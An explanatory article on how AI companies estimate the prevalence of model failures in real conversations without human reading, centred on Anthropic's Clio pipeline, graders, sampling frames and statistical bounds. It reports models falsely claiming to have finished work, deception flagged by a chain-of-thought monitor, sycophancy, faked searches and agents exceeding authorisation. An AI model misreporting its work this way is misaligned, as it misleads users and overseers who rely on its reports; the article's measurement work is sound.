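# Measuring how often AI failures occur in real conversations without reading them

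## What is counted, and why it is done without reading the conversations

Companies that run AI chat assistants hold records of millions of people's conversations with them. Some of these companies now use language models, the same kind of system that writes the replies, to analyse the records. A model summarises or labels each conversation, software groups similar ones, and staff see totals and general descriptions. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made public in December 2024.

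Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for and to spot misuse nobody had anticipated. Similar analysis might also help determine how often a known fault in a model occurs in ordinary use, which safety testing does not establish.

### Whether a failure happens, and how often

Much safety testing is red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail. A failure found this way (a red-team finding) shows that the model can fail like that, but it is poor evidence of how often the failure occurs, because the testers chose their inputs to cause it.

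OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the successor to o3, acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed to have finished work it had not done. o3 is a reasoning model, which means it produces a long chain of thought before it answers. To measure the problem, OpenAI built tasks that o3 could not complete. The coding tasks contained an insurmountable obstacle, such as missing network access. In the browsing tasks, the web tool did not work or returned error codes. A third test asked about images that OpenAI had removed. o3's responses were deceptive 47% of the time on the coding tasks, 61% with the broken browser and 87% with the missing images.

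OpenAI also ran a monitor, a model that looks for signs of deception in the chain of thought, over a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses. The test figures are roughly 10 to 18 times as high. The 4.8% covers every type of deception OpenAI looked for, some of it minor, so false claims of finished work make up only part of it.

There is no contradiction between these numbers. The overall rate of a failure is a sum over all the situations that users put the model in:

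P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

The broken-browser test estimates P(failure | situation) for one situation, but not P(situation), which is how often browsers break in real use. The 61% failure rate from the test would add about 1.2 percentage points to o3's overall rate if browsers broke in 2% of responses, but only about 0.06 points if they broke in 0.1%.

The gap can be much larger than in the o3 case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model from March 2026, broke the company's harassment policy in 21% of its replies to prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused failures before. In ChatGPT traffic after release, the measured rate was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, about 330 times lower. Tests can also miss failures that occur in production. The model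 produced no extremist content on the selected prompts, but it did in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies in production.

The companies already know this. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic. When OpenAI and Anthropic stress-tested each other's models, they said they aimed to explore what the models might attempt, not to estimate how likely such behavior was in the real world.

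### Prevalence and its four parts

A red-team finding does not include the failure's prevalence, which is the number of units in which the failure occurs divided by the number of units examined. Prevalence is well defined only once four things are fixed.

The failure pattern is the class of behaviour that the count covers. For example, a tester may have caught the model claiming to have run a test suite that it never ran. Whoever does the counting has to decide whether the same class includes half-finished work described as finished, and whether it includes invented excuses. These decisions affect the results. OpenAI found GPT-5 Thinking less deceptive than o3 in every category but one. In that category, the "deception" was leaving out citations that the instructions demanded, often when no relevant citation existed.

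Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. Suppose 400 people hold 1,000 conversations containing 5,000 replies (or assistant turns). The model falsely claims to have finished work in 60 of those replies, which are spread over 50 conversations that belong to 10 people. A headline could correctly give the prevalence as 1.2% of turns, 5% of conversations or 2.5% of users.

The choice of which users to measure matters because different users make different requests. In early live traffic for GPT-5's faster version, OpenAI found that sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) was 69% lower than with the previous model among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

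The period is the part of a published figure most easily left vague. Williams and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, from 7 to 21 days after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The choice matters because, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within the life of one model than it changed from that model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions over the same weeks make the comparison less certain.

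### What a flag is worth

A company counts flags from a grader, a language model instructed to decide whether a conversation or turn shows the failure pattern. This count doesn't measure prevalence directly, because graders miss some failures and flag some conversations or turns that have none. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 conversations, 50 of which actually contain a false claim that work was finished.

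| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim present | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| No false claim | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, here 42 of 50, or 84%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 940 of 950, or 98.9%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 42 of 52, or 81%. The sensitivity and precision match OpenAI's estimates for its deception monitor (OpenAI calls sensitivity "recall").

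With these numbers, 5.2% of conversations are flagged, which is close to the true 5% because the 8 missed cases and the 10 false flags almost cancel. They no longer cancel when the failure is much rarer. Precision also depends on how common the failure is in the graded material, while the other two measures need not. OpenAI estimated its 81% precision on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, so the figure applies to live traffic only if deception was about as common in that set as in real use.

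The grader also needs enough evidence to detect a failure. A transcript in which the model reports that all the tests pass looks the same whether or not the model ran them. OpenAI's monitor could read the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI notes that deception is much harder to study in models without a readable one.

### Why staff do not simply read the logs

Having people read a random sample of conversations and count the failures would be simpler. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, gives four reasons against relying on human readers and open data. Users share sensitive personal and business information with assistants. Reviewing conversations is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Companies also face competitive pressure not to release usage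 data, since rivals could learn about their customers from it.

These reasons are not equally strong. The volume of messages is a weak obstacle to measuring common failures, because a sample does not have to grow with the traffic. A small team could read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, enough to estimate a 5% failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Volume is decisive when failures are rare. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Thinking used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns. A reader would have to go through about 2,800 turns to find each case, and a sample of 1,000 turns would probably contain none. A model can read on that scale cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running 100,000 conversations through Clio costs $48.81.

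Companies are reluctant to publish their chat logs for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot do the count themselves. This reluctance does not stop a company's own staff from reading the logs. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing public chat data, describes the logs of the big chatbots as largely opaque to open research.

Privacy is the one reason that applies however small the sample, and it has shaped the method most. Like Anthropic, OpenAI used automated classifiers to process conversations without human review in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of emotional engagement with ChatGPT.

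The totals are produced without people reading the conversations, but people still read some conversations for other reasons. Anthropic's public announcement, *Clio* (2024), explains that the company's Trust and Safety team, which enforces its rules of use, can trace a suspicious group of conversations to the individual accounts behind it. For these investigations, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections and restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff, who may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. To check the tool, Tamkin and colleagues also had reviewers compare 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries of them.

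### Where Clio came from

Before Clio, researchers who wanted to know how people talk to chatbots relied mostly on public collections, of which *WildChat* (2024) comes up most often. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked for the right to publish the conversations in return. Visitors needed no account but had to accept a data agreement and then confirm a second time. Between April 2023 and May 2024, this produced 1,039,785 publicly released conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses. A similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations with 25 models. Most of those conversations came through Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, and a demonstration page for the Vicuna model, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

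WildChat is useful for testing automated counting because it is public. Outsiders can run a pipeline on it and then read the conversations to see what the pipeline got wrong. It is much less useful as a guide to prevalence in a commercial product. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset there is, but also cites research finding that heavy users dominate it compared with a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suspect that WildChat's free, anonymous access encouraged people to bring sensitive or forbidden tasks. Consistent with this, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat as toxic, against 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

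Collecting more conversations has not fixed this. A later version has 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid traffic that did not look like conversation.

Clio's technique also had predecessors. Tamkin and colleagues name LLooM, TnT-LLM and Nomic's software, which all group texts by similarity of meaning and then have a model describe each group. Other researchers had already studied company logs on a smaller scale. One team, for example, sorted 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations into 25 kinds of use. Clio worked at a larger scale, with a first published analysis of one million Claude conversations, and added privacy filters between the conversations and the analyst.

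Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to find issues that nobody had thought of, because they say red-teaming can only test for issues that testers think to look for. Counting a failure that testers have already found requires a more accurate tool, since a newly discovered pattern can be worth knowing about even when its measured size is badly off.

The estimate can go wrong at four steps: sampling, summarising, labelling and grouping. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a model falsely claims to have finished its work. The sample may leave out business customers and programmers who reach the model through other software, whose long coding tasks are a likely place for such claims. A summary may record that the user wanted a bug fixed but omit that the model wrongly reported fixing it. A grader may accept a false claim, or flag an honest report of partial success. And because the failure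 can occur in any kind of task, grouping by topic may scatter the cases over hundreds of groups, with too few in any one group for its description to mention them.

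## How Clio turns conversations into counts

Clio takes a set of conversations and groups those that a model has summarised in similar terms. Each group, called a cluster, gets a title, a short description and a size. Clio was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reported on a pilot that let three outside research groups design their own studies with the tool. The method has changed little. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) refers readers to the 2024 paper for the details and describes the current prompts as substantially the same.

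### From a transcript to a cluster

An analyst first chooses a target dataset, usually an unfiltered sample of Claude traffic. The analyst can narrow it with a text search or have a model select conversations on a particular subject. Software then converts the transcripts to a standard format.

The next stage extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation, such as its language or the task the user wanted done. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a model has to read the conversation and answer a question about it. Tamkin and colleagues mostly used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for this.

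The Clio paper includes a WildChat conversation in which the user asks "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm", meaning how to put less load on the graphics processor while training a language model further. For the facet covering the user's overall request, Haiku has to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without personal details or proper nouns and without assuming good or bad faith. The prompt supplies the opening words of the answer, so every summary starts the same way. Haiku wrote that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

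Every later stage of the grouping uses only the sentence describing the user's request, not the conversation itself. That sentence leaves out the assistant's reply, so this facet omits any false claim the assistant made.

A public embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, then turns the sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. The model places sentences with similar meanings close together. A request to save memory while training a model should land near the GPU question, and a request for a wedding speech should land far from it.

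To group the points, Clio uses k-means, a standard algorithm in which the analyst sets the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

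Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary i, and μ_c(i) is the centre of the cluster that summary i belongs to.

K-means puts every conversation into exactly one cluster, however badly it fits, and produces k clusters whether or not the data contains k distinct kinds of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuous spread without clear gaps, but say k-means works surprisingly well for marking out neighbourhoods in it. A cluster's size still depends on where the boundaries fall. Tamkin and colleagues raise k with the size of the dataset, to many thousands if necessary. They keep the exact values secret because someone planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice.

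A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The GPU question ended up in the cluster named "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

Thousands of such titles are too many to browse, so Sonnet arranges them in a hierarchy. The full list may not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so software first sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Sonnet proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match what they now contain. The number of clusters shrinks by a constant ratio from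 each level to the next:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With L = 3 levels, 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 at the top, the ratio between levels is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters. Clio placed the GPU question in a middle-level category on machine learning algorithms and then in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which also includes a question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

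Analysts see the result as a map or a tree. They can open a category to see the clusters beneath it and colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of conversations in which Claude refused.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81. Of that, $45.00 is for Haiku to read the conversations and extract facets, $3.75 is for titling with Sonnet, and $0.06 is for the hierarchy. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, or roughly 750 words, so a long coding session costs correspondingly more to read. The current cost may differ because Tamkin and colleagues planned to move Clio to newer Claude models as they appeared.

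### Where the privacy protections act

Clio has four layers of privacy protection at different stages of its pipeline. They aim to remove anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

| Privacy layer | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Private details left out of summaries | Facet extraction | The prompt tells Haiku to omit names, places and other identifying details |
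| Aggregation thresholds | After k-means | Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts |
| Private details left out of cluster descriptions | Titling | The prompt tells Sonnet to omit private information |
| Automated audit | Before display | Sonnet scores each title and description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio deletes clusters that reveal too much |

On the audit's scale, a 2 means the text could identify a specific company, website or school. A 3, the lowest acceptable score, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

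The two prompt instructions affect only the wording, and models don't always follow them. In another of the paper's WildChat examples, the summary kept the name of the game the user was asking about. The thresholds and the audit matter more for counting, because they delete whole clusters and so remove the conversations in them from the displayed results.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic staff also reviewed every cluster before releasing it to the outside researchers, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. These clusters held between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations. For misuse, Anthropic withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and released descriptions of what they were attempting. Some red-team findings are ways around the safeguards, so they are likely to be missing from the released data.

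### Cluster size or a fixed question

An analyst can use the size of a Clio cluster to see how common a type of conversation is. Tamkin and colleagues report, for example, that "Web and mobile application development", a category no one had to define beforehand, made up over 10% of a million Claude.ai conversations.

The method works poorly for a failure that testers have already found, because clusters based on the user's request scatter cases of that failure across many tasks. The analyst could cluster on a different facet, such as what the assistant did wrong, but a model asked that question will usually name a fault even when there was none. Anthropic gives the example of an imaginary facet about users' attitudes to running, where Claude might infer a dislike of running from a request for book recommendations. If the model has to name a fault in every conversation, the clusters will overstate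 how often and how badly the assistant fails.

The cluster titles add to the exaggeration. Clio prompts the model to be specific about harm and, when building the hierarchy, to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps an investigator who doesn't want to miss anything, but it also means that ordinary agreement with a user may appear under the label "uncritical sycophancy", to use Anthropic's example. The total for clusters with alarming titles therefore depends partly on how the prompts are worded.

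Cluster sizes can also change when user behaviour hasn't. K-means may split one behaviour between clusters if Claude describes it in two different ways, and it may group several small topics together. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a cluster grew from 0.4% of traffic to 0.6% between two months, an analyst could not tell from the sizes alone whether the behaviour had spread or the cluster now included conversations that would previously have gone into a similar one. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, so a conversation about several topics counts towards only one of them. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic.

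An analyst can avoid the grouping by writing a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "did the assistant claim unfinished work was done?" A model answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the share of "yes" answers is the estimated prevalence.

This method suits a known red-team finding much better. The analyst already knows what to look for, so they don't need to discover categories in the data, and they can ask the same question about next month's sample. Anthropic likewise advises outside researchers to use categorical classifiers to measure prevalence and open-ended clusters for a qualitative picture of what each category contains. At the prices in the 2024 estimate, a yes-or-no question would cost only about $33 per 100,000 conversations, since the model writes almost nothing and Clio has no clusters to title.

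Many conversations contain no task that the assistant could finish or fail to finish, so the question should include a "not applicable" answer. Suppose the model examines 1,000 conversations, finds a task in 300 of them, and answers "yes" for 15. The estimated prevalence is 1.5% of all conversations but 5% of conversations with a task, and readers need to know which figure is meant. Clio also accepts numeric answers, so an analyst could ask how many false claims each conversation contains, instead of whether it contains any, and compare the total with the number of turns.

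Wording is a bigger problem, because the tool prevents researchers from reading a conversation to see why they got a particular answer. Anthropic says its own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups in the pilot could not do this on Claude data, since every round would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. In a University of Oxford group's study, Anthropic withheld one whole facet because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

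Clio's published accuracy figures come from facets that describe what a conversation was about, so they don't establish how accurately Clio detects an assistant's false claims to have finished a task. Anthropic warns against citing the figures for facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the 2024 paper did not validate. A company that wants to publish a figure for false claims of completion would first have to test the grader on that question.

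Clustering works better than grading each conversation separately when no single conversation shows the problem. In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines, according to the public announcement by Tamkin and colleagues. Many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic, but none of the individual conversations broke the rules, so a grader checking each one for violations could correctly have answered "no" every time. The abuse became visible because the requests landed in one large cluster, and Anthropic removed the accounts after investigating them.

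Two other cases also depended on patterns across conversations. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. A false claim of finished work is different because the claim and the unfinished work are normally in the same conversation, so a grader can look for it one conversation at a time if the transcript contains enough evidence.

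### Filtering first and clustering afterwards

Analysts can combine the methods by selecting conversations with a fixed question and then clustering them. Anthropic did this in the months before the 2024 US general election. Haiku labeled each conversation "yes" or "no" for whether it related at all to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio clustered the conversations labeled "yes", and the Trust and Safety team reviewed the clusters.

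Many of the clusters were harmless, such as one in which people asked Claude to explain the American political system. For others, the team ran Clio again, read some conversations, and removed accounts where it found violations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

The filter was deliberately broad because the team was looking for harms it had not thought of, but this makes it poorly suited to counting those harms. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. These percentages include students asking how elections work, so they measure interest in the subject and don't show how much of the activity was misuse.

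Anthropic used the same approach in October 2024, when it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the results to adjust its safety measures and act against accounts, but the paper gives no rate for any failure. Anthropic's safeguards researchers have since worked on another way of monitoring this feature, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues present in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* as promising but early research.

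An analyst counting a known failure would use a narrow filter. The number of "yes" answers to the question about unfinished work gives the count, and clustering those conversations by task shows where the failures occur. Clustering can also reveal the filter's mistakes. When Tamkin and colleagues clustered conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, they found whole clusters of harmless material, such as job seekers' CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An analyst who found a similar cluster among supposed false claims of finished work would know to rewrite the question before trusting the total.

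To find what the filter missed, Tamkin and colleagues used a random sample of 500,000 conversations, because a sample of only flagged conversations would leave out the misses. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and they looked for clusters with high scores that the safety classifiers had seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so some apparent misses could be Claude's mistakes.

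Running both facets on the whole sample also makes it possible to separate how common a situation is from how often the model fails in it. Suppose a grader answers "yes" for 1,200 of 100,000 conversations, and 700 of those are coding tasks. Coding then accounts for 58% of the flagged failures, but that alone doesn't make coding riskier than other work. If the sample contains 35,000 coding conversations, the flagged rate is 2% for coding and about 0.8% for everything else:

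0.35 × 2% + 0.65 × 0.77% ≈ 1.2%

The more finely the analyst divides the tasks, the more often a combination of task and failure will have too few users for Clio to show it.

### Research runs and safety runs

The analyses behind Anthropic's published usage statistics use all four privacy layers. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit, and authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it, as they did with the search-engine spammers.

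Anthropic still presents the two uses as separate. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes the safety tool as "a different version of Clio". But when a research run finds violations of the rules, Anthropic's standard practice is now to share the aggregated data with its Safeguards team, which handles enforcement.

The two kinds of run can give different counts for the same failure, partly because they may cover different traffic. Safety investigations include some of the traffic from developers who use Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface (API). The usage statistics in the 2024 paper cover only the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, and the 2026 pilot also excluded API customers. If false claims of finished work are more common in software that developers have built on Claude, a safety run could find a higher rate than a research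 run in the same week, even if both rates were correct.

Safety runs also often start from conversations that someone has already filtered. If 20% of the conversations in an election run concerned campaign material, that 20% would be a share of only the conversations that passed the filter. To get a share of all traffic, the analyst would have to multiply it by the fraction that passed. If 1% passed, the result would be 0.2%.

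Deleting small clusters can lower the measured failure rate even when the conversations are identical. Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations belong to clusters describing one failure, and 80 of those conversations are in clusters too small to meet the thresholds. A safety run would show all 500, or 0.5%. A research run that dropped the small clusters would show 420, or 0.42%. If a fixed question were answered "yes" for the same 500 conversations, either run would show 0.5%, because the thresholds would apply to the 500 as a single category.

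## Which conversations are sampled, and what a zero count means

A published failure rate describes only the conversations the company could have sampled, known as the sampling frame. In the two best-documented cases, these are mostly consumer chats. Tamkin and colleagues excluded API, Team and Enterprise customers from Clio's published results, as well as organisations with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations Anthropic has agreed not to keep.

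For OpenAI's 2026 study, Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history), employee traffic, Enterprise and API customers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet handle. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and warn that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

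| Traffic left out | By which company | Failures that a count is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| API | Both | Failures inside other companies' software, where there may be nobody reading each reply |
| Enterprise plans, and Team plans at Anthropic | Both | Mistakes with a business's internal documents and systems |
| Zero-retention customers | Anthropic | Failures specific to work with highly confidential data |
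| Codex | OpenAI | Damaging commands and edits, and false reports of finished coding work |
| Employee traffic | OpenAI | Failures while staff use models inside the company, sometimes before release |
| Temporary Chats and users who refuse training use | OpenAI | Failures in conversations that people most want to keep private |
| Chats with attachments | OpenAI | Misread or invented contents of files |

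The last column is an inference from the kind of work each group does. Most of these exclusions follow from contracts, privacy choices or technical limits, so there is no reason to expect the missing traffic to fail at the same rate as the rest. If f is the share of all conversations inside the frame, the overall rate is:

P(failure) = f × P(failure inside the frame) + (1 − f) × P(failure outside it)

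Suppose 80% of conversations can be sampled and 0.1% of those contain the failure, while 2% of the remaining conversations do. The overall rate is 0.48%, nearly five times the published 0.1%. A larger sample from the same 80% would not correct the underestimate.

For their analysis of chatbot use in *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) also excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. These exclusions may matter little for estimating how many messages concern cooking or homework. But a failure count with the same exclusions would miss any harm specific to minors and many of the people OpenAI had already caught misusing the model.

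### Failures by agents that use tools

The largest gap concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending network requests. An agent can delete the wrong files, leak a password or go beyond what the user authorised. A model in an ordinary chat usually has no access to the user's files, so a low rate of deleted files in consumer chat provides almost no evidence about agents.

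False claims that work is finished occur in ordinary chat, but they are harder to notice after an agent has worked through a long task. Williams and colleagues note that an agent can call tools hundreds of times in a typical run.

The gap grows as people move their work out of the chat window. In an earlier edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that API customers use Claude more for coding and office administration than Claude.ai users do. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding tasks continue to move from Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. This shift can make a model seem to improve. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished a task in 5% of coding conversations and 1% of others. If coding falls from 30% to 20% of chat conversations, the rate of false claims in chat falls from 2.2% to 1.8%, even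 though the model's behavior has not changed.

Anthropic's tool can analyse some of this traffic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used it to study millions of interactions in the public API and in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic was publishing usage data for the API separately from data for conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). These publications widen the range of traffic studied, but usage breakdowns don't measure how often the AI fails.

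API data may also lack the context a grader needs. According to notes on the third-party site jc-aiwiki, the autonomy study examined API traffic one tool call at a time and could not reconstruct whole agent sessions. A grader looking for false claims of finished work needs both the claim and the record of what the agent did, which are often many calls apart. The researchers did have whole sessions from Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for software engineering.

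OpenAI has also studied agents separately from its main sample. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, drawn from the subset for which they had the full state of the code. Failure rates in these runs may not carry over to customers, because the users were employees of an AI company working on its own code.

### From turns to conversations and users

Even with a fixed frame, the figure changes with the unit, and how much it changes depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose a failure occurs in 30 of every 100,000 assistant turns, close to the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking using its browser as a calculator. If every conversation has ten turns and each turn fails independently, the share of conversations with at least one failure is:

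1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10 ≈ 0.30%

If failures occur in 30 of every 100,000 turns, and each conversation has ten turns with at most one failure, then 300 in 100,000 conversations are affected, ten times the rate per turn. But failures often occur in the same conversation, because a model that has made a false claim may repeat it when the user asks a follow-up question. If affected conversations contain five failures each on average, only 60 in 100,000 are affected. If all ten turns fail in each affected conversation, the figure is 30 in 100,000, the same as the rate per turn.

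To convert a rate per turn into the number of users affected each week, an analyst needs to know how much people use the product. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, an average of 25.7 each. With one reply per message, a rate of 30 failures per 100,000 turns would mean 5.4 million failures a week. Dividing that by the average number of failures per affected person gives the number of people affected.

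| How the failures are spread | Per 100,000 turns | Per 100,000 ten-turn conversations | Per 100,000 weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30 | 300 | 769 |
| Five per affected conversation, one such conversation per affected user | 30 | 60 | 154 |
| Ten per affected conversation, two such conversations per affected user | 30 | 30 | 39 |

The rate per turn is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the number of people affected differs by a factor of about 20, from 5.4 million to 270,000.

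Real data show this kind of bunching. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Users average 25.7 messages a week, so if the flagged messages were spread at random, they would come from about 0.26% of users. The reported share is lower, which implies that an affected user sends nearly four such messages a week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, or about five messages per affected user. These conversions are rough because the message volume dates from July and the rates from October. The rates also describe what users wrote, and the model may have responded well.

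OpenAI's third pair of figures, for suicide, can't be converted like this because the two percentages differ in definition as well as unit. The first is the 0.15% of weekly users whose conversations had explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The second is 0.05% of messages, and it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* gives similar evidence of bunching. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most people triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

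Failures can also cluster in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely after many messages. The ten-turn calculation gives every turn the same risk, so it would understate the danger of a very long conversation and overstate that of a short one.

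Which turns are graded determines whether an analyst can see any of this. Williams and colleagues' graders each labelled only the final assistant turn of a transcript. That suits a per-turn estimate, but it can't show whether failures cluster in the same conversations. Some failures also can't be identified from any single turn. OpenAI, describing its work on recognising context in sensitive conversations, says that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, so a grader may need the whole conversation, or several from the same person.

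Sampling can unintentionally change the unit being measured. In their work on Clio, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random to describe overall Claude.ai use, so a long conversation counted as much as a short one. To compare languages, they drew random replies and then kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be included.

Suppose 900 conversations have two replies each and 100 have 30, and a failure occurs in 1% of the short conversations and 10% of the long ones. Sampling conversations gives a failure rate of 1.9%. Drawing a small sample of replies instead could give a rate as high as 6.6%, because 62.5% of the replies are in long conversations. The rate could be lower than that because this method cuts each transcript off at the sampled reply and misses any later failures.

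Agents make the choice of unit even harder. At 30 failures per 100,000 tool calls, an agent that makes 300 independent calls has an 8.6% chance of at least one failure. A sample can also understate rates per user. One Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, or 1.7 sessions per person. Users of the tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the sample probably contains only a small part of what each person did. The share of people with a failure in the sample would then be well below the share who experienced one.

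### What zero cases can rule out

Sometimes a grader examines a large sample and finds nothing. That doesn't show that the failure never happens, but it does limit how common the failure can be. Let p be the true prevalence, N the number of conversations in a random sample, and s the grader's sensitivity. The grader flags a true case in any one conversation with probability s × p, so the chance of finding none at all is:

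P(zero cases) = (1 − s × p)^N

To get an upper 95% limit, the analyst finds the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives a simple approximation for large N:

p ≈ 3 / (s × N)

If the true rate were above this limit, more than 95% of samples this size would contain at least one case.

With a perfect grader and a million conversations, the limit is 3 per million. At a sensitivity of 0.9, it rises to 3.3 per million, or one conversation in 300,000. At 0.3, it is 10 per million, or one in 100,000. The same formula applies to a million sampled turns. If that sample contained zero cases, a product with 18 billion replies a week could still have up to 60,000 failures a week at a sensitivity of 0.9, or 180,000 at 0.3.

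The sensitivity estimate has to be right for this particular failure. A company that has never found a case in real traffic must test its grader on invented examples or red-team findings. If these are more blatant than real cases, the company will overestimate the sensitivity and publish a limit that is too low. Zero here also means zero true cases found. The grader would probably raise some false flags, which somebody would have to check first.

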